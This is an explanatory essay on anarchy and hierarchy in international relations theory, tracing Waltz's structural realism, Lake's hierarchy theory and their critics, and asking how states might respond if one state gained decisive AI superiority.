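# Anarchy and hierarchy in international politics, and what each implies if one state gains decisive AI superiority

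## What anarchy, hierarchy and authority mean between states

In political science, anarchy means that no political unit is entitled to give another orders, while hierarchy means that some are. Since the late 1970s, most theories of international politics have assumed that states live in anarchy. A smaller group of scholars agrees that the world as a whole is anarchic but argues that many pairs of states are not, because one state in the pair has come to accept the other's right to command it, at least in some matters.

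The disagreement matters most when one state pulls far ahead of the rest. Suppose AI allowed one state to overpower all the others. The others might combine against it, pooling money, computer chips and armies while they still could. They might give way only where it forced them to, and resist wherever it wasn't watching. Or they might accept its authority on terms, obeying it in some matters in return for protection and a share of what the technology produces. A government would prepare very differently for the first response than for the last, and which to prepare for depends a good deal on whether authority between states exists at all.

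### The basic terms

In this literature, a state is a government together with the territory and people it rules, which other states recognise as a state. Uruguay is a state in this sense, but Texas is not, even though it is larger and richer. An international system is a set of states that deal with one another closely enough that each must take account of what the others do. The European states of 1914 formed such a system, as became clear when Austria-Hungary's war on Serbia drew in Russia, Germany, France and Britain within about a week.

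Anarchy is the absence of any authority above states. The word comes from the Greek for "without a ruler" and does not imply chaos here. Canada and the United States have no common ruler, yet there has been no war across their border since 1815. In 1986, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, found that the United States had broken international law by backing armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment, and no higher authority could make it comply. The UN Security Council comes closest to being such an authority, since UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and it has no army of its own, so it cannot compel the most powerful states to obey.

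A state relies on self-help when it must provide for its own security because no one else has a duty to provide it. Switzerland, for example, belongs to no military alliance and has conscription and enough bomb-shelter places for nearly its whole population.

Hierarchy is an arrangement in which some units are entitled to command and others are obliged to obey, as in an army. Between states, the clearest cases have been protectorates and similar arrangements. Under a 1949 treaty that remained in force until 2007, Bhutan agreed to follow India's advice in its external relations, and India agreed not to interfere in Bhutan's internal affairs. Hierarchy can therefore cover one area of policy without covering others, as the treaty did.

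Some scholars use "hierarchy" much more loosely, for any ranking of states by wealth, prestige or supposed civilisation. Paul K. MacDonald, in *Embedded authority* (2017), objects that this loses what is distinctive about hierarchy, namely that it is a relationship of authority in which the dominant party has at least some control over the subordinate one. The narrower sense is the useful one here, because if any ranking counted, nobody could deny that the world is hierarchical.

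The definitions of anarchy and hierarchy depend mostly on authority, which is a right to command that those commanded accept as binding. Coercion is getting one's way by force or the threat of it. A shopkeeper who pays both taxes and protection money would consider it an offence to evade the taxes, but not to avoid paying the gang. In the standard example of coercion between states, Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague on the night of 14 March 1939, and the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed his country over to Germany before morning. Nothing suggests that Hácha thought Germany had any right to be obeyed.

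Authority is harder to tell apart from mere power than these examples suggest. Governments with authority still imprison people, and a weak state has every reason to flatter a strong one, so neither force nor polite language settles the question. A sceptic could say that Bhutan, a country of well under a million people between India and China, signed its treaty because it had to, and that the treaty only made India's power look respectable. To answer the sceptic, we would need to know whether Bhutan kept to the arrangement when India was not watching, and whether its leaders regarded departing from it as a breach or merely as a risk. Evidence of that kind is scarce, as MacDonald's account would lead us to expect. MacDonald finds that authority between states depends less on written law and formal procedure than authority within states does, and more on informal practice and quiet manipulation.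 Treaties as explicit as Bhutan's are unusual.

Balancing means countering a stronger state, either by building up one's own strength (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing). Britain balanced internally before 1914 when it answered Germany's naval programme with more battleships, and France and Russia balanced externally when they allied in 1894. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or more threatening state, as Italy did when it entered the war on Germany's side in June 1940, with France already collapsing.

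Bandwagoning differs from accepting authority, though the two can look very similar because both put a weaker state on a stronger one's side. A state that bandwagons joins the side it expects to win and can switch sides later. Mussolini, for example, sided with Germany for a share of the spoils and did not concede it any right to give Italy orders.

Preponderance is a distribution of power in which one state is far more powerful than any other. It may be limited to one region, as with the United States in the Americas since about 1900. Preponderance across the whole international system is usually called unipolarity, and the usual example is the United States after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

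### Inequality, dependence and authority

Writers on world politics, and on AI in particular, often conflate three claims: that one state is stronger than another, that the second state relies on the first, and that the first is in charge of the second. Any one of these can be true of two invented states, Aldmar and Brenn, without the other two.

Inequality of power is a difference in overall capabilities, such as wealth, population, technology and armed forces. In a hypothetical case, Aldmar has ten times Brenn's income and an army ten times as large. An ocean lies between them, they hardly trade, and Aldmar's government has no views on how Brenn should behave. Brenn would lose a war with Aldmar, and its planners no doubt think about that, but it needs nothing from Aldmar and takes no instructions from it.

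Now suppose the two countries are neighbours with equal wealth and arms. Brenn heats its homes with gas that arrives through a single pipeline from Aldmar, and it would take five years to arrange another supply. Brenn is dependent on Aldmar, meaning that it would suffer badly if the relationship ended and could not replace it soon. This gives Aldmar more power over Brenn where gas is concerned, though the two remain equal in their overall means. Aldmar could force Brenn to change its foreign policy by threatening to cut off the gas, but Brenn would call this blackmail, and the threat would not create a duty to comply.

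In the third and least familiar version, Aldmar and Brenn are again equal in strength, and Brenn now buys its gas from several suppliers. The two countries once shared a crown, and Brenn has kept Aldmar's high court as its final court of appeal. Some of the rulings go against Brenn's government, which complains but carries them out because it regards the court as entitled to decide. Aldmar therefore has authority over Brenn in one narrow field, though it is no stronger than Brenn and does not control its supplies. Brenn could repeal the arrangement next year, but the rulings are binding until it does.

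States rarely accept that another state has authority over them. When one does, the state giving commands is nearly always stronger, and the one obeying usually depends on it for something. People therefore confuse authority with power and dependence, which leads to serious errors in reasoning about AI. A state with far better AI than its neighbours has more power than they do, more or less by definition. If they run their hospitals and ministries on its models, they depend on it as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes how weaker states could lose access to data, models or compute (the processing power on which AI runs) in a dispute over taxation or the moderation of online content. Weaker states can be this vulnerable without granting that the leading state has a right to tell them what to do. The number of governments that buy a country's chips or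 rent its models is therefore evidence of dependence, but it would take a separate argument to show that it is also evidence of authority.

### The two theories

Structural realism, also called neorealism, is the theory most closely tied to the idea of anarchy. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set it out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which defines the structure of a political system by how its units are arranged, what tasks they perform and how power is distributed among them. The theory is called "structural" because Waltz traced the struggle for power to states' situation, whereas earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had traced it largely to human nature. In a 2009 article, *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, the best-known structural realist after Waltz, reduces Waltz's starting point to two assumptions: that states are the key actors in a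 system with no higher authority above them, and that they want above all to survive and therefore to guard their sovereignty, their right to run their own affairs. Mearsheimer agrees with Waltz about anarchy, but in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he argues that states seek as much power as they can get, whereas Waltz sees them as mostly content to be secure.

Hierarchy theory is a looser body of work. Its principal author is David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who set out his theory in the article *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) and the book *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). Lake holds that authority between states rests on an exchange between the dominant state and the subordinate one. Others explain it differently. MacDonald, for instance, gives more weight to the networks of intermediaries through whom a dominant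 state works.

Lake accepts that the system as a whole is anarchic, but thinks it is a mistake to infer that every relationship inside it must be anarchic too. Logicians call this a fallacy of division. For example, nobody is in charge of a crowd in a railway station, yet many of the people in it answer to a parent or an employer. The two theories can therefore share a definition of anarchy and agree that it describes the world as a whole, but they disagree about how much one can infer from this about relations between any two states.

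### Decisive AI superiority

Decisive AI superiority is a lead in AI large enough for one state to defeat or coerce all other states combined, with losses its leaders would accept. A state that could beat any single rival but would lose to a coalition has only preponderance. The condition about losses matters mainly because of nuclear weapons. A state that could win every battle but would still lose several cities to retaliation does not have decisive superiority unless its leaders would accept that loss. The threshold therefore depends partly on what leaders will tolerate, so measuring computing power cannot establish exactly where it lies.

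The idea of decisive AI superiority comes from the "decisive strategic advantage" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as strategic superiority sufficient for "complete world domination", and adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Decisive AI superiority is narrower because its holder has to be a state, whereas Bostrom's advantage could belong to a company or an AI system, and because it covers only the ability to defeat or coerce. Dominating the world would also mean governing it afterwards, and structural realists and hierarchy theorists disagree about whether others would let themselves be governed.

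People in the AI industry have their own phrases for something similar. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of "decisive economic and military advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong essay, treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems too quick, because Amodei, as the essay reports, pairs military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Military superiority is inequality of power, but offering other countries terms is much closer to what Lake means by authority.

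A lead in AI also need not be decisive. Much of the writing on this concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building AGI would not by itself make the United States or China dominant. Either state would still need to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence at a cost competitive with other ways of doing the same jobs, and sometimes the conversion might not work at all.

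Decisive superiority as defined here need not last, but how long states expect it to last affects what they do. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, examines when an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance. On one view, rivals invest, imitate and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, and the only real uncertainty is how fast. On the other, AGI could let the leader entrench itself and hold its rivals back permanently. A state that expected to lose its superiority within a year would have a strong reason to use it quickly, and its rivals would have a strong reason to wait.

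No state held decisive AI superiority in December 2026. The United States had the strongest AI models, but it could not use that lead to disarm China or Russia, or to make either obey, without consequences that no American government would accept.

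## Waltz's argument from anarchy to like units and balances of power

In chapters 5 and 6 of *Theory of International Politics* (pp. 79–128), Kenneth Waltz tried to explain why so much in international politics stays the same when states, rulers and creeds keep changing. A modern reader can follow the quarrels in Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War without much help, for example, although an ancient Greek city had little in common with a modern country. Waltz concluded that the explanation must lie in the situation states share, and above all in the fact that nobody rules over them.

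He does not number his steps, and he announces in chapter 5 that states are alike but gives most of his reasons in chapter 6. In logical order, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. *Premise.* The structure of a political system consists of the principle that orders its parts, the functions of those parts, and the distribution of capabilities among them (pp. 81–82, 100–101).
2. *Premise.* The ordering principle among states is anarchy (p. 88).
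3. *Premise.* States want, at the least, to survive (pp. 91–92).
4. *Conclusion from 2 and 3.* Each state must see to its own security (pp. 104, 111).
5. *Premise.* Specialising is risky for a state in that position, because its partners may gain more than it does (p. 105) and because it may come to depend on them (p. 106).
6. *Conclusion from 4 and 5.* States go on performing the same tasks as one another, which makes them like units (pp. 93, 96–97, 104).
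7. *Conclusion from 1, 2 and 6.* While anarchy lasts, one international structure can differ from another only in the distribution of capabilities (pp. 93, 101).
8. *Premise.* States that compete badly suffer for it, and states copy those that compete well (pp. 77, 118, 127).
9. *Premise.* A state or coalition much stronger than the rest endangers them (pp. 126–127).
10. *Conclusion from 3, 4, 8 and 9.* States tend to counter the strongest among them, so balances of power keep forming, whether or not anyone wants one (pp. 119, 121, 128).

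### The three parts of a structure

Waltz uses "structure" to mean the arrangement of a system's parts, apart from the characteristics of the parts themselves. He gives a domestic example by comparing British prime ministers with American presidents (pp. 82–87). A prime minister has usually served a long apprenticeship in Parliament and must keep a party together to stay in office, whereas a president needs neither the apprenticeship nor a united party in Congress. The two offices therefore produce different habits of leadership, which persist as their occupants change.

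The same example illustrates each part of the definition. A government's ordering principle is hierarchy, so a cabinet can give the army orders. Its parts have different functions. Courts try cases, and the treasury collects taxes. Their capabilities also vary, so a legislature may be strong in one country and weak in another.

The ordering principle between states is anarchy. Ruggie (1983), in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, describes this as a horizontal organisation of authority, and contrasts it with the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's view that unequal economic exchange organised the world. Waltz allows no third ordering principle besides anarchy and hierarchy, and he thinks any authority that appears between states quickly turns out to be capability in another form (p. 88). Other scholars have disputed both claims.

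The second part of the definition, which specifies the functions of the units, is unnecessary under anarchy. Waltz writes that relations of coordination among a system's units imply "their sameness" (p. 93), and that the criterion therefore drops out (p. 101). If every state performs the same functions, listing them cannot help distinguish one international system from another.

The remaining part of Waltz's structure is how capabilities are spread across states. He excludes each state's own strength because it is a fact about that state rather than about the system (pp. 97–98). In practice he counts great powers, and he cares most about whether there are two or several. Two great powers must rely mainly on their own efforts, while several can also look for allies among themselves.

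On Waltz's definition, an international structure changes only if someone establishes a government over states or if the distribution of power shifts enough to alter the number of great powers. In a 2000 article, he called nuclear weapons the greatest of all unit-level changes but held that they had left the anarchic structure in place, since states still had to look after themselves. By the same reasoning, AI would change the structure only if it added or removed great powers, or if it allowed one state to establish a government over the others. Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, rejects Waltz's definition but concedes that most of the field still takes it for granted.

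### What "like units" means

Waltz calls states alike, even ones as different as China and Tuvalu, only in the sense that each is an autonomous political unit, which he treats as another way of saying that each is sovereign (p. 95). States vary enormously in size, wealth, power and form of government, but nearly all of them make and enforce laws, raise revenue and provide for their own defence (pp. 96–97). They have the same jobs to do and differ in how well they can do them, whereas the parts of a single government, such as an army and a fisheries ministry, have different jobs.

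A state is sovereign in Waltz's sense if it decides for itself how to cope with its problems, including whether to ask for help and accept commitments in return. This doesn't require much freedom of action. Sovereign states, he says, may be under pressure from every side and "able to do hardly anything just as they would like to" (p. 96). Finland turned down American Marshall aid in 1947 because its leaders feared the Soviet reaction. They badly wanted the money and had very little real choice, but the Finnish government made the decision, so Finland was still sovereign by Waltz's definition.

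The standard is permissive enough that Bhutan would probably have met it too, even while its treaty bound it to follow India's advice in foreign affairs, because Waltz lets a sovereign state limit its own freedom by making commitments. One could object that a test Bhutan passes excludes hardly any recognised state, so "states are alike" begins to look true by definition. Waltz means something more substantial, that states are alike in what they do as well as in their standing, but that claim needs a separate argument.

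### Markets, selection and imitation

Waltz borrows his account of how structure works from economics (pp. 89–93). In a town with a dozen bakers, each would like to work less and charge more. Because customers can go to another baker, each ends up working harder and charging less, and a price emerges that no baker chose. The bakers create the market by pursuing their own interests, but once it exists, none of them can ignore it, because a baker who doubled the price of a loaf would soon have no customers.

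Waltz argues that international systems arise in the same unplanned way, from states each pursuing their own ends, and then constrain the states that produced them (pp. 90–91). He explicitly assumes that states seek survival as firms seek profit. He grants that some states may care more about other goals, but they cannot pursue most of those goals if they no longer exist. He also notes that governments limit what firms may do to one another, for example by forbidding a baker to burn down a rival's shop, but nobody enforces such limits on states.

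Two mechanisms connect the structure to what states do, and one is selection. Firms that suit their market prosper, whether through cleverness or luck, and others go bankrupt. After a while the survivors look as though someone had designed them for the market. Waltz thinks competition among states works similarly, and that states which do not follow successful practices "fall by the wayside" (pp. 77, 118).

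States also become alike by imitating one another. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the main continental powers and Japan soon copied its military staff system (p. 127). States adopt one another's diplomatic conduct too. When Trotsky became the Bolsheviks' first commissar for foreign affairs, he expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the commissariat. By 1922, Soviet diplomats were attending the Genoa conference and behaving much like other diplomats (pp. 127–128).

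Selection lets Waltz avoid assuming that states are rational, though many readers wrongly attribute that assumption to him. Mearsheimer collects the evidence in *Reckless States and Realism*, including Waltz's remark at a 2008 conference in his honour: "I don't like the word rationality." Waltz's argument requires only that some states respond sensibly to their situation and that the rest suffer for failing to. These conditions may be too weak to support his conclusions, and if they are, we should have less confidence in the balances he predicts.

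### Why states don't specialise

Inside a country, people specialise because they can rely on others for what they don't produce. A surgeon needn't grow potatoes or guard her own house. If states specialised in the same way, one might run a navy for a whole region while another handled its police and a third grew its food. States would then differ as much as a government's departments do. Waltz thinks anarchy prevents this by giving each state two reasons not to specialise.

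The first is that the other party may gain more. Waltz imagines two states dividing a gain two to one, and says the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other (p. 105). A state that feels insecure therefore has to ask who will gain more, not just whether both will gain.

Suppose the invented states Aldmar and Brenn each begin with 100 units of wealth, and a trade agreement would bring Aldmar 20 more each year and Brenn 10. After one year Aldmar has 120 and Brenn has 110, a gap that hardly seems alarming. After ten years they have 300 and 200. Brenn is twice as rich as it was, but its neighbour is now 50 percent richer than it is, and if wealth buys armies, Brenn may reasonably regret signing. This can happen even if neither government has bad intentions. Waltz says it is enough for each to be unsure what the other will want later.

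The arithmetic supports Waltz less well if the two states start out unequal. If Aldmar began with 200 and Brenn with 100, the same two-to-one division would always leave Aldmar exactly twice as rich as Brenn, so an unequal gain need not make a weak state relatively weaker. Now suppose that Aldmar, Brenn and a third state, Corrin, all begin with 100, and that Aldmar will sign with either of the others. If Brenn refuses, Corrin takes the 10 instead, and after a year Brenn is behind both of them. When there are many possible partners, worrying about relative position can therefore be a reason to cooperate. Waltz's first brake works best between two close rivals with few alternatives, which roughly fits the United States and the Soviet Union when he was writing, but not most pairs of states.

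The second reason is fear of dependence (p. 106). The more a state specialises, the more it must buy from others, and the more they can harm it by refusing to sell. Waltz observes that states, like other organisations, try to control what they depend on or to depend on it less, and he thinks this explains much of both empire-building and attempts at self-sufficiency. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the Americans cut it off in the summer of 1941. Within months, Japan had gone to war and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. After the 1973 oil shock, France instead reduced its dependence by building enough nuclear reactors to supply about three-quarters of its electricity.

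Waltz's step from anarchy to likeness depends on these two constraints. Without them, states could divide labour thoroughly among themselves even though nobody rules over them. The constraints give each state a reason to keep its own army, treasury and courts, even when a neighbour could provide the same services more cheaply. But Waltz says on the same page that small and poorly endowed states may not resist dependence, because resisting is too great a burden for them. His argument for likeness therefore applies mainly to states strong enough to stay independent, although the likeness he claims on page 93 is supposed to hold for all states.

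### How balances form

Waltz says that balance-of-power politics prevails wherever the order is anarchic and its units wish to survive (p. 121). States need not be equal, peaceful or in favor of balance. He describes their aims as ranging from self-preservation at a minimum to universal domination at a maximum (p. 118), and he expects balances to form in either case, because attempts at domination alarm all other states.

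Suppose that Aldmar now has a strength of 100, Brenn 70 and Corrin 60, and that Aldmar is preparing for war. Brenn could help Aldmar defeat Corrin, but it would then be alone with a neighbour that was already stronger and had just gained more strength. If Brenn joins Corrin instead, they have a combined strength of 130 against Aldmar's 100, and neither partner is strong enough to conquer the other easily. Brenn would therefore do better to side with Corrin, even if it dislikes Corrin and admires Aldmar.

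Waltz contrasts balancing among states with contests for leadership inside a country (pp. 125–126). When an American party chooses its presidential candidate, the contenders at first combine to stop whoever is ahead. Once one of them looks certain to win, nearly all the others declare their support, because losing a nomination doesn't threaten their safety and they may get jobs. A state that loses, however, may find itself at the winner's mercy. Waltz therefore concludes that "balancing, not bandwagoning, is the behavior induced by the system" (p. 126). He adds that if states wanted as much power as possible, they would join the stronger side, and the result would be a world hegemony.

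Waltz attaches two conditions to this. Secondary states flock to the weaker side "if they are free to choose", and they are safer there only if the coalition becomes strong enough to deter an attack (p. 127). If Aldmar's strength rises from 100 to 150, the second condition fails, since Brenn and Corrin together still have only 130. Decisive AI superiority means, by definition, that no possible coalition could become strong enough to deter an attack. By Waltz's reasoning, states therefore have a strong motive to combine while a rival is approaching decisive superiority, but much less once the rival has reached it.

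### How Waltz would test the theory

Waltz admits that his predictions are indeterminate (p. 124). Balance is a loosely defined condition that comes and goes, so it is hard to say that any given distribution of power refutes the theory. A state's internal affairs also affect how it responds to external pressure. The theory does not predict which alliances will form or when, and Waltz doesn't think it should. He compares it to the theory of gravity, which nobody expects to explain the path of a falling leaf (p. 121).

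Waltz proposes to look for confirmation in hard cases, where states balanced despite strong reasons not to (p. 125). One is the alliance between France, a republic born of revolution, and Russia, an autocracy that banned the Marseillaise. In 1891 the tsar nevertheless stood bareheaded while a band played it for a visiting French squadron. Waltz also cites the two superpowers after 1945. The United States had dismantled most of its wartime forces and clearly wanted to stay disarmed, but it rearmed. The Soviet Union kept about three million men under arms and pursued costly new weapons even though the war had devastated it.

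Waltz also suggests comparisons across fields (p. 123). Firms and states have little in common except their structure, so if competition affects both in similar ways, that supports the idea that structure causes those effects.

Hard cases are better evidence than easy ones, but Waltz chose cases in which states did balance. These cases show that the pressure to balance can overcome ideology and exhaustion, but not how often it does so, which would require a count of the occasions when states faced a growing power and did little or nothing. Military budgets offer a sharper test because they could count against the theory in a way that a loose description of the balance cannot. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Waltz* draws out the implication that military spending should grow faster on the weaker side than on the stronger, whatever either side believes about the other's intentions.

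### Whether the premises are enough for balancing

Mearsheimer accepts most of Waltz's premises but doubts that Waltz's conclusions follow from them. If states often act foolishly, as Waltz allows, it is hard to see why they would balance reliably. Some will misread the danger, leave balancing to others, or join the aggressor. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer points to the other powers' failure to stop Prussia between 1862 and 1870, when Bismarck won three wars and transformed the European balance, and to the failure to contain Germany in the 1930s. Waltz could reply that a coalition did eventually form and Hitler lost. But Mearsheimer asks what would have happened if Germany had not invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, a difficult question for Waltz's theory. Even if balances "recurrently form" over a century, they may form too late to protect a particular state, as they did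 for Poland in 1939.

The same article also argues that a sensible state has good reason to become much stronger than it would otherwise need to be if it may one day face a reckless state and cannot count on its allies to behave sensibly. In some circumstances it would even have reason to start a preventive war, as Mearsheimer thinks Germany's neighbours might have done in 1936. Waltz wants states to be content with an "appropriate" amount of power, but if he is right about how badly states behave, that amount may be as much as they can get.

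Waltz's list of conditions for balancing also leaves out a premise, that states have some reason to fear one another. If every state wanted only to survive, and every state knew this about all the others, both of the conditions on page 121 would be met, but no state would have a reason to fear another, and so none would have a reason to balance. Waltz mentions a source of fear on page 105, which is each state's uncertainty about what the other will intend in future. The premise is easy to add, but the prediction then rests on what states can know about one another as well as on the absence of a ruler. Anything that made intentions much easier to read ought therefore to weaken the pressure to balance.

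Mearsheimer's own theory, offensive realism, adds three assumptions to anarchy and the wish to survive. He lists them in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006): great powers all have some offensive military capability, states can never be certain of one another's intentions, and great powers calculate rationally. He concludes that a great power should seek hegemony in its region when it can, because no smaller margin of strength is really safe. Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, summarises this as a warning that a great power risks its survival if it fails to pursue hegemony. When a state blunders, Waltz can assign the blunder to a separate theory of foreign policy, which Mearsheimer calls an "escape hatch". Mearsheimer treats each such blunder as evidence against his own theory, and he accepts that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was one. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's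 Offensive Realism*, argues that the assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality, as Mearsheimer states them, do not produce a world of relentless hegemony-seeking.

### Whether sameness comes from anarchy or from selection

There is a more basic objection to the step from anarchy to likeness. On page 93 Waltz writes as though sameness followed directly from anarchy. It does if "like" just means "sovereign", since units under anarchy all lack a superior. But sovereign units need not perform the same tasks, and Waltz needs them to in order to drop functions from the definition of structure. If "like" means performing the same tasks, competition has to make states alike, either by making them afraid to specialise or by harming those that specialise anyway.

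Selection only weakly supports the claim that states become alike. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out that natural selection makes a population uniform because organisms that lack a useful trait die out, while states very rarely cease to exist. Waltz himself writes that few states die while many firms do (p. 95), two pages after saying that states are alike. Imitation could also make states alike, but the notes argue that we have no reason to expect thorough enough imitation unless survival depends on it or we assume something further about what political leaders want. Waltz had hoped to avoid assumptions about what leaders want.

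Waltz has a partial answer, which is that competition can weaken a state without destroying it. Sweden was a great power in 1700 but had lost that status a generation later, after losing a long war with Russia. If selection works by demotion, it could keep the great powers alike, because those that fell behind in raising money and armies would cease to be great powers. This fits what Waltz says about small states being unable to resist dependence, but it doesn't explain why small states should be alike, and some of them are not. Iceland, for example, has no army and has left its defence to NATO and the United States for more than seventy years without being conquered.

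Waltz's best example of imitation raises the same difficulty. Britain and the United States did not copy the Prussian staff system after 1870, and he explains that they stood outside the immediate arena of competition (p. 127). The explanation is plausible, but anarchy cannot account for the difference between these two states and France, because all three lacked a higher authority. Only France was in imminent danger from a Prussian-style army. That difference in danger can explain why they responded differently, and the danger of competition varies by place and century.

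Anarchy therefore makes states alike when it is combined with considerable danger, and mostly when those states are able to meet the danger themselves. Where the danger is slight, or someone else is willing to deal with it, Waltz's premises allow states to perform quite different functions even with no government above them.

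## Whether anarchy is an ordering principle and states are functionally alike

Nearly all of Waltz's critics agree with him that nobody governs the world, but they doubt that this has all the consequences he claims. Waltz treats the absence of government both as the principle that orders relations among states and as the reason states are functionally alike. If he is wrong about either point, two anarchic systems with the same number of great powers could differ in important ways that his theory cannot describe.

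### The change from medieval to modern Europe

Ruggie's *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* argues that Waltz's definition of structure misses the most important change in international politics in a thousand years, the shift from the medieval to the modern system. Europe had no common government in 1200, since neither the pope nor the Holy Roman Emperor could make other rulers obey, and it had none in 1700 either. Waltz counts the medieval system as an anarchy, so by his definition the only structural change between those dates could have been in the distribution of capabilities.

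Medieval rulers drew no clear line between home and foreign affairs. Ruggie borrows an example from the historian Joseph Strayer, in which a king of France sends letters to three men on the same day. The count of Flanders is his unruly vassal. The count of Luxembourg is a prince of the Holy Roman Empire but also draws an annual pension from the French king. The king of Sicily rules his own country but belongs to the French royal house. It is hard to say which of these letters is foreign policy. Even in 1547, each of France's four secretaries of state handled one quarter of the kingdom and the foreign states on that side.

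Ruggie calls this arrangement heteronomy. It rested on the fief, land that came with obligations and the right to judge and govern the people living there. Several people could have titles to the same land, and two rulers could each be the other's lord for different pieces of land. Modern states treat territory more like private property, from which the owner may exclude everyone else.

Ruggie concludes that Waltz misread the sociological term "differentiation". Waltz took it to mean that units do different jobs, and he dropped it because states all do the same ones. Ruggie takes it to mean the principle that separates units from one another. Suppose ten families each own a fenced farm, while ten others share an estate where one family may cut the wood, another may graze the meadow and a third collects rent from both. Nobody governs either group, but the two groups will quarrel about different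 things, and the number of strong families in each would not explain why.

Ruggie also thinks Waltz left out a cause of change, which Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist on whom Waltz relied, called dynamic density. Durkheim held that societies change form as their members deal with one another more often, more quickly and in more ways. Ruggie suggests that growing populations and wider markets put this kind of pressure on medieval property rights until exclusive ownership replaced them.

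Waltz replied in a 1986 volume that opens with Keohane's *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*. He admired Ruggie's history but denied that it described a change of structure. In Durkheim's account, a society changes type when similar parts become different and start to depend on one another, as when self-sufficient villages turn into a town of specialists. New property rules did not make Europe's rulers different or dependent in this way, and they had to look after themselves in 1700 as they had in 1200. Waltz therefore classed property relations, like nuclear weapons, as characteristics of units.

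Waltz also asks where additions to the definition of structure would stop. If property relations belong in it because they affect how states deal with one another, then so do weapons and ideologies, and the definition would eventually include everything important. A simple definition can also apply to very different places. In his 1986 reply, Waltz finds much the same political conduct in China's Warring States period and in the India of Kautilya, to whom tradition attributes an ancient manual of statecraft.

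This is a good answer to the claim that heteronomy belongs in the structure because it was important. But Waltz still has to count great powers, and to do that he must know where one ends and the next begins. In 1159 Henry II was king of England but also, as duke of Normandy and Aquitaine, a vassal of Louis VII of France, so it is unclear whether Norman knights added to England's strength or France's. That summer Henry marched on Toulouse with a large army, then withdrew after Louis entered the city. One explanation, dating back to chroniclers of the time, is that he would not attack his own lord. He may also have had trouble feeding his men, and it's hard to know how much his duty to Louis influenced him. If it mattered at all, Louis's title restrained Henry in a way that a count of capabilities would miss.

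### Whether medieval lords behaved like states

Waltz could set such cases aside if medieval lords generally acted as states do, whatever their titles. Markus Fischer (1992) tried to show that they did in *Feudal Europe, 800–1300*, which compares what medieval people said about politics with how they behaved. Their writings described a single Christian community whose members shared, cooperated and kept the law. In practice, Fischer argued, lords sought exclusive control of territory, formed alliances, balanced against stronger neighbours and settled disputes by force. They preyed on the clergy, some of whom tried to organise an armed defence. Even vassalage, which looks like a legal bond, often worked as an alignment between a stronger lord and a weaker one. If Fischer is right, anarchy produces conflict even among people who believe they belong to one community.

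Hall and Kratochwil (1993), in *Medieval tales*, accused Fischer of misreading other theorists and misusing history. Fischer cites a page by the sociologist Norbert Elias to support the claim that ideas gave kings a little influence beyond the reach of their armies. According to Hall and Kratochwil, the page explains why Germany stayed centralised for longer than France, and repeated foreign invasion is one of the reasons it gives. A neorealist would have expected invasion to make lords balance or leave the fighting to others. Fischer also relied heavily on Georges Duby's studies of the Mâconnais, a district of Burgundy, and Hall and Kratochwil note that the historian Susan Reynolds considered such French regional studies rather pessimistic. Fischer defended his sample and his citations in the same issue of the journal.

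Their larger disagreement is over where a lord's interests came from. According to an E-International Relations review of a book by Andrew Latham, the critics thought that culture had defined these interests and that neorealists wrongly took them as given. Hall and Kratochwil rely on a distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. A speed limit regulates driving, which people could do without it, whereas the rules of chess are constitutive because checkmate couldn't exist without them. If medieval rules were partly constitutive, they made men vassals or crusaders and so gave them new interests, as well as restraining how they pursued the interests they already had.

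The First Crusade is hard to explain with a theory in which lords chiefly want to keep their land. After Pope Urban II's appeal in 1095, thousands of knights left for Jerusalem at great expense, many of them drawn by the spiritual benefits he had promised. Fischer's defenders could reply that Bohemond, one of the leaders, kept Antioch for himself after the crusaders took it in 1098. But most of the survivors went home.

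Other cases fit both accounts, so they can't show which theory is better. In 1202 Philip II of France summoned King John of England to answer a complaint from some of John's vassals in France. John stayed away, Philip's court declared his French lands forfeit, and by 1204 Philip had conquered Normandy. Fischer would see a ruler seizing a rival's province when he had the chance. Ruggie would point out that Philip was enforcing a right he held as John's lord, and that the judgment gave Norman barons a lawful reason to change sides.

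Teschke (1998), in *Geopolitical relations in the European middle ages*, also describes medieval politics as violent but explains the violence differently. Lords lived on what their peasants produced, so the obvious way for a lord to get richer was to take more land and peasants. Teschke argues that this led to conflict between lords and peasants, among lords, and between the lords of one realm and outside powers. On this account, lords could have fought much as states do without anarchy being the main reason. Rulers who grew rich in some other way might fight less, even with no government above them. This is a serious difficulty for Fischer, because his evidence shows that lords fought but does not separate the effect of anarchy from that of how they made their living.

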